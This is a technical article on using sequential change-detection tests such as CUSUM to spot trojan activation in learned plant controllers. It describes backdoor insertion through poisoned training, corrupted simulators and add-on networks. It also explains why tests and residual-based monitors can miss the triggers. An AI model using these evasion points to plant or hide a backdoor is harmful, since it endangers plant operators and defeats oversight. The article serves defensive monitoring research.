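# Statistical change detection for trojan activation in deployed plant controllers

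## Learned plant controllers, hidden triggers and the task of the monitor

Statistical change detection is a branch of statistics that uses a stream of measurements to detect when the process behind them has changed. Engineers have long applied it to machinery and production quality. A newer use is monitoring industrial controllers trained by machine learning. An attacker who tampers with such a controller can hide a trojan, or backdoor, in it. The controller then runs the plant well until a particular condition triggers the hidden behaviour. A monitor that tracks the controller's commands and the plant's response might detect the change early enough for someone to act.

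### The control loop and the learned controller

A plant controller repeatedly reads sensors (temperatures, pressures, flows, liquid levels), computes a command and sends it to an actuator such as a valve, pump or heater. Each command changes the plant, which affects the sensor readings that determine the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop. Many industrial loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a fixed formula that corrects a reading based on its present error, accumulated past error and rate of change. For harder jobs, engineers use advanced process control, which typically relies on a model of the plant to coordinate several actuators.

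A learned controller, or policy, replaces the formula with a trained model. Developers often train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out commands, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. The control loop stays the same, but the controller's behavior is harder to predict. An engineer can work out what a PID formula will do from its three tuning constants, but a neural network may have a hundred thousand parameters or more, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to a combination of readings that did not occur in training.

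Such controllers already run real equipment. One runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran both valves for 35 days without operators taking over. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control. These figures come from Yokogawa and ENEOS, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage.

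ENEOS introduced the controller in stages. The team first trained it on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand before the controller got direct control. Rule-based limits still constrain its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic protections that act when a reading crosses a fixed limit) remain active. Operators can also switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

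AI functions that began as a special project are now standard in CENTUM, Yokogawa's control system for whole plants. The company announced this on 17 November in a press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), with sales starting on 19 November. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), from the automatically written French news digest Le Fil IA, describes the AI as another block inside the field controller. Operators follow it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The digest also mentions a gas-treatment unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia that uses several coordinated agents, with results still preliminary.

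### Trojan, trigger and payload

A trojan is hidden behaviour that is built into a model and stays dormant until a trigger activates it. The trigger can be a reading, a plant state or a sequence of events, and the payload is the series of harmful commands that the controller then issues. For example, a column controller might hold its level correctly for two years, then drive the steam valve fully open (the payload) when feed temperature and level reach one particular combination (the trigger).

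*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, by Jiang, Liu and Kong, formally defines the trigger as a set of states, and the backdoor behaviour as a sequence of actions that starts from one of those states and ends in the violation of a safety constraint. In all other states, the policy should act like a normal one. The attack targets policies trained by safe reinforcement learning, which is meant to prevent accidents by encoding safety rules in the reward, and uses that training method to cause accidents.

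Jiang and colleagues tested their attacks on a simulated point robot that had to complete tasks such as reaching a goal without touching hazards. They let the attacker interfere with between 0.5% and 2% of training steps. In one variant, the policy turned dangerous once the robot came within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe region, so the attacker didn't have to falsify a sensor reading at that moment. One such attack produced safety violations in 60% of episodes at the 2% setting. Away from the trigger, the policy made nearly the same progress towards its goal as an untampered one. In the variant where the attacker falsifies a sensor reading to activate the trojan, however, poisoning more of the training made the attack less stealthy, because violations became more frequent even without the trigger.

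In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an attacker can insert a backdoor. The attacker can tamper with the agent while the developer trains it, or download a finished agent, retrain it to contain the backdoor and publish it again. The second route was less reliable in their robotic tasks. With ordinary retraining, the backdoor produced the intended action at a rate of only 0.178, although combining several common training techniques raised that to 0.418.

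### Two attacks from 2026

The attack by Jiang and colleagues required control over the rewards during training, and they suggested a malicious third-party simulator as the practical way to get it. In many set-ups, however, the simulator only receives commands and returns the next state, and the developer computes the rewards elsewhere. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that an attacker needs no access to the rewards.

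In Rathbun and colleagues' attack, Daze, the attacker releases a working simulator with a hidden alteration. The simulator occasionally presents the trigger to the agent during training. If the agent responds with the command the attacker wants, training continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator executes random commands in place of the agent's own for a while. Random commands do badly at almost any task, so the agent earns less under the developer's own, unaltered reward calculation, and through ordinary training it learns to give the target command when the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal in the altered simulator gives the target command whenever the trigger is present, and is also optimal at the real task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best strategy, which seems a safe assumption for a chemical plant.

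Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three simulated robot-control tasks, with the trigger in 1% of training steps. In 92% to 98% of triggered states, every component of the trojaned agents' commands was within 0.2 of the target. Without the trigger, these agents scored 6% lower than clean agents in one task and slightly higher in the other two. Older attacks, which unlike Daze alter the rewards, reached 0% to 66% on the same tasks. The researchers had to adapt the older attacks to continuous commands themselves, so the comparison may overstate Daze's advantage. Continuous commands are still the relevant case for valves.

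The trigger in those three tasks was an artificial flag added to the agent's input, which no plant would have. The hardware tests are more realistic because the robots relied only on depth cameras. Once the trigger was in view, a wheeled Turtlebot that normally crossed an intersection without a collision accelerated straight ahead, almost never turning, and crashed. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table swung sharply left and dropped it. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to physical robot, but they don't measure how reliably it does so. The published speed record for the Turtlebot covers only two runs.

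*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the original controller's weights unchanged. The target is a simulated two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and returns to a charging station. Its controller is a network of about 100,000 parameters. The attacker adds a second network of fewer than 5,000 parameters, which receives the same inputs, the robot's pose and destination, and outputs a number that multiplies both wheel speeds. Almost everywhere, this number is close to 1 and has almost no effect. Inside a 20 by 20 cm zone around the charging station, it drops to 0 in one version of the attack, which stops the robot, and rises to 10 in the other, which makes the robot lurch forward. The attacker can add the second network after training, for instance through a software update, and does not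 need the training data.

Younesi and colleagues score how far the multiplier departs from normal on a scale where 1 is the full trained change. The freezing version scores 0.901 inside the zone and 0.011 outside, and the accelerating version scores 0.925 inside and 0.034 outside. If the full change is from 1 to 10, as the training labels imply, then 0.034 corresponds to an average error of about 0.3 in the multiplier, or wheel speeds roughly 30% off, while the trojan should be inactive. Most of that error presumably falls near the edge of the zone, since the multiplier stays close to 1 for most of the trip, but a crudely built trojan can still leave traces before it activates.

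Both results concern robots and neural networks, so applying them to a process plant takes some inference. Judging by the name of its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, the Yokkaichi controller uses kernel methods, an older family of function-fitting techniques. But its developers trained it on a simulator, and staff have kept refining the model, so a corrupted simulator or a corrupted update could also occur at a plant. Nothing in the accounts of the project suggests that either has occurred there.

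### Why tests before deployment can miss the trigger

Suppose a trigger occupies a fraction *p* of the situations a tester might draw at random. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of hitting it. A 20 by 20 cm zone on a floor 4 metres square is 1/400 of the area, so about 1,200 random positions would be enough, which gives the attacker little protection. However, Younesi and colleagues point out that a trigger can combine position with heading and destination. If the trigger also requires a heading within a 10-degree window, the tester needs about 43,000 tests, and if it further requires one destination out of 400, about 17 million.

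The trojan in the paper's demonstration is easier to catch than this arithmetic suggests. The robot routinely visits the charging station, so a single docking during acceptance testing would have exposed the trojan, unless it was added in a later update.

A plant cannot run millions of tests. If the Yokkaichi model made a recommendation every 15 minutes, as often as operators had been adjusting the valves, six months of review covered about 17,500 decisions. By the same rule, that is enough to expose a trigger present in one of every 5,800 situations. The review tested fewer distinct situations than that number suggests, because a column stays in a few operating conditions for long periods and successive decisions are similar. Some triggers never occur in normal operation. Rathbun and colleagues define triggered states as lying outside the ordinary ones, so good performance in testing, however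 long it lasts, is no evidence that the trojan is absent.

The other option is to inspect the model or its origins. Ma and colleagues found that backdoors leave the training loss abnormally sharp, meaning that small changes to the parameters change the loss a great deal, and they propose this as a warning sign. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code the developer can read. Both checks are worth making, but they require access to the model's internals or the simulator's code, which the buyer of a packaged controller may not have. Rathbun and colleagues also concede that code analysis is fallible. Any backdoor these checks miss will be detected during operation, if at all.

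### What the monitor has to do

At each step the monitor receives the sensor readings, the controller's command and the plant's response. For weeks or years these follow the baseline, which is the statistics of operation believed to be trigger-free. Then, at an unknown time, the trigger fires and the payload begins. The monitor has to raise one alarm soon after that time, and preferably not before it, without prior information about the trigger or the form of the payload.

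A monitor's usefulness depends on three quantities. Detection delay is the time between the trigger firing and the alarm. Mean time to false alarm is the average time the monitor runs before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Time to damage is the time between the trigger firing and the point when the plant is harmed or can no longer be saved. A more sensitive monitor has a shorter detection delay but raises more false alarms, and the theory of sequential tests gives exact formulas for this tradeoff. At Yokkaichi, the natural response to an alarm would be to stop the AI, which would return two awkward valves to other means of control and lose some of the steam saving. If false alarms make operators do this every week, they will soon stop trusting the monitor.

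Choosing a baseline is hard. Rathbun and colleagues note that existing defences assume a supply of clean training data, which a victim of Daze lacks because the simulator is corrupt. Records from the real plant avoid this problem if the trigger did not fire during collection. The monitor also cannot treat every surprising command as suspect. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the 35-day test operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller was working properly, so a monitor that flagged those movements would have raised false alarms.

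The monitor also has to read the command that reaches the actuator. In the design of Younesi and colleagues, the main network keeps producing sensible wheel speeds throughout the attack, and the second network causes the harm by multiplying them. A monitor that recorded only the main network's output would miss the attack.

No one appears to have published a test of a sequential detector on a trojaned controller in an industrial plant. The evidence comes from related work on trojaned policies in games and robots, attack detection in industrial control systems, and the mathematics of sequential tests. The time available for detection differs widely between these settings. Younesi and colleagues' robot updates its commands every 0.2 seconds, and they expect that people would recognise a sudden acceleration only after the collision. A column that operators could manage with an adjustment every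 15 minutes probably allows more time, but how much depends on what the payload does with the valves.

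## How likelihood-ratio and CUSUM tests detect a change

A single reading rarely shows that a trigger has fired, because noise and ordinary disturbances constantly move the readings, and a payload designed to avoid detection may move them by less. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the example of a noise signal whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500. The change is invisible on a plot, but a sequential test detected it after about 500 more samples.

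Sequential tests add up small pieces of evidence until the total crosses a set threshold. Their mathematical guarantees hold when the data meet the tests' assumptions, but data from a trojaned controller may not.

### The evidence in one observation

Suppose the monitor has two probability densities for the quantity it watches: f₀ for the baseline and f₁ for operation after the trigger has fired. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is

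z = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio z is positive when x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative when x is less probable. At z = 0.7, for example, x is about twice as probable after the change as before it. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add.

Take a measurement with Gaussian noise, in units that make its baseline mean 0 and its standard deviation 1, and suppose the trigger raises the mean by μ. Then

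z = μx − μ²/2

For a shift of one standard deviation (μ = 1), a reading of 1.5 gives z = +1, a reading of 0.5 gives 0, and a reading of 0 gives −0.5. A single z is weak evidence, since about 31% of baseline readings exceed 0.5 and so give a positive z even though no shift has occurred.

The average of z is more dependable because it is negative before the change and positive after it whenever the two densities differ. The average after the change is the information rate, I, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. In the Gaussian example, I = μ²/2, so a shift half as large gives a quarter of the evidence per sample.

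### From Wald's test to Page's

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, decides whether all the observations in a stream come from f₀ or all come from f₁, assuming the stream never changes from one to the other. The tester adds each new z to a running sum, accepts f₁ if the sum crosses an upper boundary, and accepts f₀ if it crosses a lower one. For error rates of 1% in both directions, the boundaries are about +4.6 and −4.6. With a one-standard-deviation shift, the test then stops after about 10 observations on average, whereas a test with a fixed sample size needs 22.

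A plant monitor reads a stream that starts under f₀ and may switch to f₁ at an unknown time. A plain running sum is slow to detect a switch that comes late. In the one-deviation example, the sum falls by half a unit per sample on average, so at one sample per second it is near −43,200 after a day of normal operation. If the trigger then fires, the sum takes about another day to climb back to zero.

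E. S. Page published the remedy in 1954. His test, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), replaces the running sum with

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t)), with S(0) = 0

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose the readings are 0.2, −0.9, 0.8 and −0.4, and that the trigger then fires and the next readings are 1.3, 0.7, 1.9 and 0.4. With μ = 1, S goes through 0, 0, 0.3 and 0 before the change, and through 0.8, 1.0, 2.4 and 2.3 after it.

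The reset discards evidence that the plant was normal in the past, which has no bearing on whether the trigger has just fired. It also removes the need to specify a starting time. S(t) is the largest sum of z over any stretch of data ending now, or zero if every such sum is negative. A single recursion therefore covers every possible change time. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on quantum systems, uses the classical form of this equivalence, in which CUSUM amounts to a series of parallel Wald tests, each without a lower boundary. The monitor needs to store only one number, and operators can use the time of the last reset to estimate when the trigger fired.

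### Lorden's criterion and the delay formula

Page designed CUSUM as a practical scheme and did not derive it from a criterion of what makes a test good. Gary Lorden supplied a criterion in 1971. Write ν for the time of the change and τ for the time of the alarm. Lorden's measure of delay is the worst case, over every ν and every history x(1), …, x(ν−1), of

E[ max(0, τ − ν) | x(1), …, x(ν−1) ]

The aim is to minimise this worst-case average delay among tests whose mean time to false alarm is at least T. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves S at zero when the change occurs, because a positive S would already be closer to the alarm threshold. An engineer can therefore measure the worst-case delay of an idealised CUSUM by simulating a change at the first sample, since S starts at zero.

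Some statisticians consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one, which takes the worst case over change times but averages over histories. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, showed that Pollak's criterion fits a change whose timing is independent of the data the monitor has seen, while Lorden's fits a change whose timing may depend on those data. Lorden's criterion suits trojans better, because the trigger is typically a plant state or a sensor reading, and the monitor records both. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the same result in terms of an adversary. The delay is Lorden's if the adversary can see the observations and choose the worst moment, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how well the test performs.

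Moustakides warns that simulations which start the change at an arbitrary time favour tests that assume such timing. Anyone evaluating a trojan monitor should therefore have the simulated plant's state trigger the trojan.

Setting the threshold to h = ln T guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least T. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023) give a short proof in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*. In the simplest case, the likelihood ratio e^z averages exactly 1 under the baseline. The proof defines a companion quantity R(t) = (R(t−1) + 1)·e^z(t), starting from zero, which grows by exactly 1 per step on average before the change. R is at least e^S whenever S is positive, so it is at least e^h when S reaches h. Because R grows by 1 per step on average, it needs at least e^h steps on average to reach that level. The mean time to false alarm is therefore at least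 e^h, which equals T when h = ln T.

After the change, S climbs by I per step on average. Starting from zero, it reaches ln T after about

detection delay ≈ ln T / I

Lorden proved that no test can improve on this by more than a fraction that shrinks to zero as T grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. Moustakides (1986) removed the restriction to large T in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proving that when the CUSUM threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of exactly T, no other test with a mean time of at least T has a smaller worst-case delay. Ritov (1990) gave a second proof in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure* by showing that CUSUM is the best response to one particular random mechanism for choosing the change time.

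The exact result needs strong assumptions:

- The monitor knows f₀ and f₁.
- Observations are independent of one another.
- They all follow f₀ before the change and f₁ after it.

Plant data break the independence assumption because each temperature reading resembles the one a second earlier, and the main harm is false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension by Tze Leung Lai that replaces each density with one conditional on the past. The delay formula still holds for large T, provided the average log-likelihood ratio after the change converges to a constant I. A payload that opens a valve a little further every minute would break the third assumption, and *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) covers such changes. The criterion also concerns average delay, and a test that minimises it does not necessarily give the best chance of an alarm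 before a fixed deadline.

### One false alarm a year

Suppose the monitor receives one independent Gaussian sample per second and the operators will accept one false alarm a year. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so ln T is about 17.3. With a shift of one standard deviation, I = 0.5 and the formula gives a delay of about 35 seconds. The simplest alternative is to alarm whenever a single reading crosses a fixed limit, as Walter Shewhart's control charts do. For the same false-alarm rate, that limit has to lie about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. The two methods compare as follows:

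| Shift (standard deviations) | Information rate I | CUSUM delay, ln T / I | CUSUM delay with a calibrated threshold | Delay of a single-sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 35 seconds | 31 seconds | 2.2 days |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 138 seconds | 114 seconds | 25 days |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 58 minutes | 37 minutes | 7 months |

The single-sample limit is poor at detecting small shifts because it uses only the current reading. After a shift of one standard deviation, a reading still has to exceed the new mean by 4.4 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, which happens about once in 190,000 samples. The limit works well for very large shifts, which it can detect within one or two readings.

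The calibrated delays are shorter because the threshold h = ln T is higher than necessary. A closer approximation, which accounts for the resets and for S's overshoot of the threshold, gives a mean time to false alarm of about six years for the one-deviation test and over 200 years for the tenth-deviation test. Lowering the threshold until simulations show one false alarm a year gives the calibrated delays, and the reduction in delay is largest for small shifts.

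Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of T. Allowing one false alarm a century instead of one a year raises ln T to 21.9 and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation to 44 seconds. The size of the shift and the sampling rate affect the delay far more. With one independent sample every 15 minutes, the interval at which operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves, and one false alarm a year, ln T is only 10.5, but the delay for the same shift is about 21 samples, or more than five hours. Faster sampling shortens the delay only if the extra samples provide independent evidence.

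### Three other tests

Engineers often use the chi-squared test to monitor control systems. At each step it squares the residuals, scales them by their normal variation, adds them up across the sensors and compares the total with a limit. It catches shifts in any direction and handles many sensors at once. In its usual form, though, it has no memory, so it shares the weakness of the single-sample limit. With one sensor and a limit set for one false alarm a year, it takes about four days to detect a one-standard-deviation shift. Running a CUSUM on the chi-squared statistic adds memory.

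An exponentially weighted average combines each new reading with past ones. It updates Z(t) = (1 − λ)·Z(t−1) + λ·x(t) and raises an alarm when Z leaves a band around the baseline mean. A small λ suits small shifts, and λ = 1 reduces the test to the single-sample limit. Unlike the CUSUM statistic S, Z has no floor at zero, so if the readings run low just before the trigger raises them, Z starts below the baseline mean and takes longer to reach the upper limit. An attacker who can choose the plant state in which the trigger fires could exploit this delay.

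The third alternative, the Shiryaev–Roberts test, uses the quantity R from the threshold proof as its statistic and alarms when R reaches T. R is the sum of the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak derived an almost optimal test of this family, under his own criterion, as a limit of Bayesian tests. For large T, the Shiryaev–Roberts delay is also ln T / I, so the choice between it and CUSUM depends on small corrections. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) calculated such corrections for CUSUM, weighted averages and several versions of Shiryaev–Roberts in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*.

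Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved Pollak's problem for every finite T. The best test is a version of R whose increments and threshold vary over time. In Tajer's Gaussian example, with one false alarm every 10 samples, this test improved on the best version of Shiryaev–Roberts by at most about 2%, and on CUSUM by more for some sizes of shift. A plant monitor works at millions of samples per false alarm, where all these tests come close to the same limit. CUSUM has the advantage that it is exactly optimal under the criterion that fits a state-dependent trigger.

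### When the size and direction of the change are unknown

The defender does not know what the payload will do, so any f₁ is a guess, and a wrong guess slows detection. In the Gaussian case, if the engineer designs the test for a shift of μ₁ and the actual shift is μ, S drifts by μ₁(μ − μ₁/2) per step. A test designed for half a deviation detects a full deviation in about 46 seconds, not much longer than the ideal 35. The opposite error delays detection much more. If the test is designed for a full deviation and the actual shift is half a deviation, the drift is zero, and S reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations, after nearly six minutes. For a shift of a tenth of a deviation, the drift is negative, and detection takes about three months. It is therefore best to design for the smallest shift that could do harm. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a formal version of this advice,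 a test built for the least favourable pair of densities in a given range, which can outperform more elaborate methods when the false-alarm requirement is moderate.

A second CUSUM with the sign reversed covers shifts in the other direction. The more general method is the generalised likelihood ratio. For every possible starting time, the monitor finds the change that best explains the data since then, computes the log-likelihood ratio for that change, and takes the largest value. For a Gaussian mean shift, the evidence in the last m readings works out at

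(sum of the last m readings)² / (2m)

and the test maximises this over m. If the last 35 readings average 1, it equals 17.5, just above the 17.3 of the yearly example. The square makes the test sensitive to both directions. In practice the threshold has to be somewhat higher than ln T, because the best-fitting change also fits some of the noise. Lorden showed that, for a standard class of densities with one unknown parameter, the delay still approaches ln T / I for every value of that parameter, as if the monitor had known it all along. One can also average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible changes instead of choosing the best, and for large T this gives the same delay.

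Neither method generally has a one-line recursion like Page's, so the monitor has to keep old data and search them again at each step. Lai's windowed versions limit the search to recent samples. The window must be long enough for the evidence to accumulate. In the yearly example, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation needs a window of about 3,450 samples, or nearly an hour.

To reduce computation, a detector can estimate the change from recent data and put the estimate into Page's recursion. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes that with a long memory, data from before the change bias the estimate, and with a short one the estimate is noisy. The windowed Chernoff-CuSum of Veeravalli and colleagues makes its estimate from the w observations before the current one. Because the estimate leaves out the current observation, the likelihood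 ratio still averages 1 under the baseline, and the threshold ln T keeps its guarantee. The delay approaches ln T / I if w grows with T but more slowly than ln T. Their proof covers a finite list of possible changes.

Their test also chooses each next measurement, usually the one that would be most informative if the current estimate were right and occasionally one at random. In their simulation, the test could read only one of ten data streams at a time. Three streams changed, two by half a deviation and one by a full deviation. With windows of 10 and 20 samples, the test detected the change sooner on average than a simpler rule that stays with one stream until that stream's evidence falls to zero. This part of the method could help where, say, an analyser can sample only one of several process streams at a time, but a plant monitor that receives every reading doesn't need it.

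All these methods test for a family of changes specified in advance. Suppose a payload jitters a valve so that the standard deviation of the readings doubles but their mean stays the same. A likelihood-ratio test for that change has an information rate of about 0.81 and would alarm in about 21 seconds in the yearly example. A CUSUM designed for a one-standard-deviation rise in the mean would take about 17 minutes to alarm.

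### When the densities themselves are unknown

Engineers often have no formula for either density, but they may have an anomaly score, such as the size of a residual, that tends to be higher when something is wrong. They then usually run Page's recursion on the score after subtracting an allowance, a constant that keeps the sum drifting downwards in normal operation.

Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, do this for a learning agent whose environment may change. They lack the probabilities that a likelihood ratio would need, so they monitor the agent's reward R(t):

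W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + R(t) − μ₀ − ησ₀)

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward before the change, estimated from a period of normal operation, and η is the allowance, which sets how large a rise in the average the test ignores. A mirror-image version detects falls. The allowance is half the shift the engineer wants to detect. For Gaussian data with η = 0.5, this test is the same, up to scale, as the likelihood-ratio CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation.

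For other data the score loses information, which delays detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, shows that the delay is D/I(s) times the optimum, where D is the information rate of the true log-likelihood ratio and I(s) is the effective rate of the score s. This factor is 1 only when the score is a scaled and shifted log-likelihood ratio. If the score captures a quarter of the available information, detection takes four times as long. The threshold ln T also no longer applies automatically, because its proof requires e^z to average at most 1 under the baseline. The engineer has to rescale the score to meet that condition or set the threshold from records of normal operation.

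Machine learning can estimate the likelihood ratio when it is unknown. A classifier trained to distinguish pre-change samples from post-change samples ideally learns to output their log-likelihood ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* shows that a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, can approximate the whole CUSUM calculation as closely as desired. Adibi, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores*, use a method that requires no training. They blur pre-change and post-change samples with Gaussian noise to obtain two smooth densities, then compare each new observation with the slopes of both. In a Gaussian simulation, their test performed close to the likelihood-ratio CUSUM, and its delay was about 91% shorter than that of an earlier slope-based test.

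These methods need examples from after the change, and a defender who had examples of the payload would already know about the trojan. Simulated attacks could replace them, but would carry the same risk as any other guess at f₁. *Sequential Change Detection Under Markov Setup With Unknown Prechange And Postchange Distributions* (2025) takes up a line of work on tests that don't need such examples. These tests use a universal code, a compression scheme that adapts to whatever data it receives, to estimate the density after the change from the incoming data. The baseline still has to come from a training record.

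### Evidence from states and commands

In a closed loop, successive readings depend on one another. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state s and command a determine the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′.

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, apply CUSUM and related tests to this setting. Each transition contributes

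z = ln( P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a) )

where P₀ and P₁ describe the plant before and after a change in its behaviour. The recursion and the delay formula carry over. When neither the size nor the kind of the change is known, the generalised likelihood ratio carries over too, with a search over possible versions of P₁. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) extends the slope-based tests to such processes, using a neural network to learn how each state depends on the one before it.

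The information rate now depends on the policy, because some commands put the plant in situations where P₀ and P₁ predict nearly the same thing. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a warehouse that holds up to 20 units and faces a change in customer demand. Under the ordering policy that was cheapest before the change, the information rate was 2.56. The most informative policy would have reached 8.45 and detected the change about three times as fast. They therefore used two thresholds, switching to the informative policy when the test statistic passed the lower one and concluding that demand had changed when it passed the upper one. This removed about 43% of the extra cost of not knowing the change time.

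In the warehouse the policy was trustworthy and the surroundings changed. When a trojan activates, the plant's physics stay the same and the policy changes, say from π₀ to π₁, where π(a | s) is the probability of command a in state s. The log-likelihood ratio of a full step, command and response together, then has two parts:

z = ln( π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + ln( P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a) )

If the monitor reads the command that reaches the actuator, P₁ equals P₀, the second part is zero, and all the evidence is in the commands. If the command is altered after the monitor reads it, as the wheel speeds are in the attack by Younesi and colleagues, the recorded commands look normal and the evidence is in the second part, because the plant's response no longer matches them. In both cases the attacker sets the information rate by choosing the payload, and the defender can choose only which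 signals to monitor.

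## Which signals change when the trigger fires

A sequential test gains evidence only from a signal whose statistics change when the trigger fires. The candidates in a control loop are the reading that reaches the controller, the command the controller computes from it, and the plant's response to that command. Whether any of these signals looks abnormal during an attack depends on the type of trigger and on what the monitor compares it with.

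### One control step in three factors

Write x(t) for the state of the plant, y(t) for the reading and u(t) for the command that reaches the actuator. The probability of one control step is a product of three factors:

p(y(t) | past) × π(u(t) | y(t)) × P(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t))

Here "past" means everything up to this moment, including the state the plant has reached. The first factor therefore describes the sensor, the second the controller and the third the plant. For a controller with memory, the second factor also depends on earlier readings. The log-likelihood ratio of a step now has a term for the reading as well as terms for the command and the plant's response. A term is zero whenever its factor is the same before and after the trigger.

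An attacker can change the first factor by falsifying a reading, or the third by disturbing the plant, for instance by partly closing a hand valve. No trigger changes the second factor, because the network's weights stay the same when a trigger fires. Ma and colleagues define a backdoor by two mappings, one from a normal state to a triggered state and one from the trigger to a target command. The attacker applies the first mapping while the controller is running, but training has already fixed the second mapping in the weights.

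If the trigger is a plant state that arises without interference, none of the three factors changes. The sensor is accurate, the network computes the same function as before, and the plant follows its usual physics. Under a true model of the plant and its trojaned controller, the activation is only a rare event. It counts as a change only when compared with what a benign controller would have done, so the monitor needs a model of benign behaviour.

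### Two blind spots

The deployed policy looks like a convenient model of benign behaviour, since it has passed its tests and the defender can run it on any reading. But as the "before" model in a likelihood ratio it provides no evidence. After the trigger fires, the commands still come from the same network, so each one contributes

ln( π(u | y) / π(u | y) ) = 0

This result comes from a derivation, not an experiment, and applies to any trojan that is part of the network. Choosing a different post-change model doesn't help, because commands drawn from π fit π better on average than they fit any other distribution. The average log-likelihood ratio is therefore negative, and the CUSUM statistic keeps falling back to zero throughout the attack.

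The same problem affects backup controllers. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a monitor that uses a redundant control algorithm to check whether the controller is sending appropriate commands. If the redundant algorithm is a second copy of the trojaned network, both copies respond to the trigger with the same harmful command. A copy can expose only tampering outside the network it duplicates, such as the added network in the attack by Younesi and colleagues.

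The second blind spot affects monitors that watch the plant's response. Such a monitor typically predicts the next measurement from the current one and the command, and then tests the residual. Urbina and colleagues explain the idea with a water tank: if the intake valve opens, the level should rise, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the controller, the actuator or the sensor. But when a trojaned controller opens the valve at the wrong time, the level rises just as the model predicts. If the plant follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), where w is ordinary disturbance, then the residual is

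x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t)) = w(t)

for every command, harmful or not. This is also a derivation. It assumes that the monitor's model f remains accurate during the attack. A payload that pushes the plant far from its usual conditions may expose errors in the model and so produce a residual by accident. The residual also moves if the attacker falsifies a sensor, disturbs the plant, or alters the command after the monitor has read it. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, analyse that last case for a benign controller, where all the evidence is in the plant's response.

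Urbina and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by asking which components a defender can trust. If the controller is compromised but the sensors and actuators are trustworthy, they consider the attack detectable by checking for bad commands. If the sensor is compromised too, they warn that the attack could go completely undetected, because the false readings make the bad commands look correct. This is an argument about system design, which they did not test on a trojaned controller. Most of the detection papers they survey assume a trustworthy controller. The same group's *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) includes the controller in its diagram of attack points, but the attacker in its experiments controls a sensor or an actuator.

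### A plant with one variable

A small invented plant makes it possible to compare the signals numerically. It has one state, which a sensor measures exactly once per second:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

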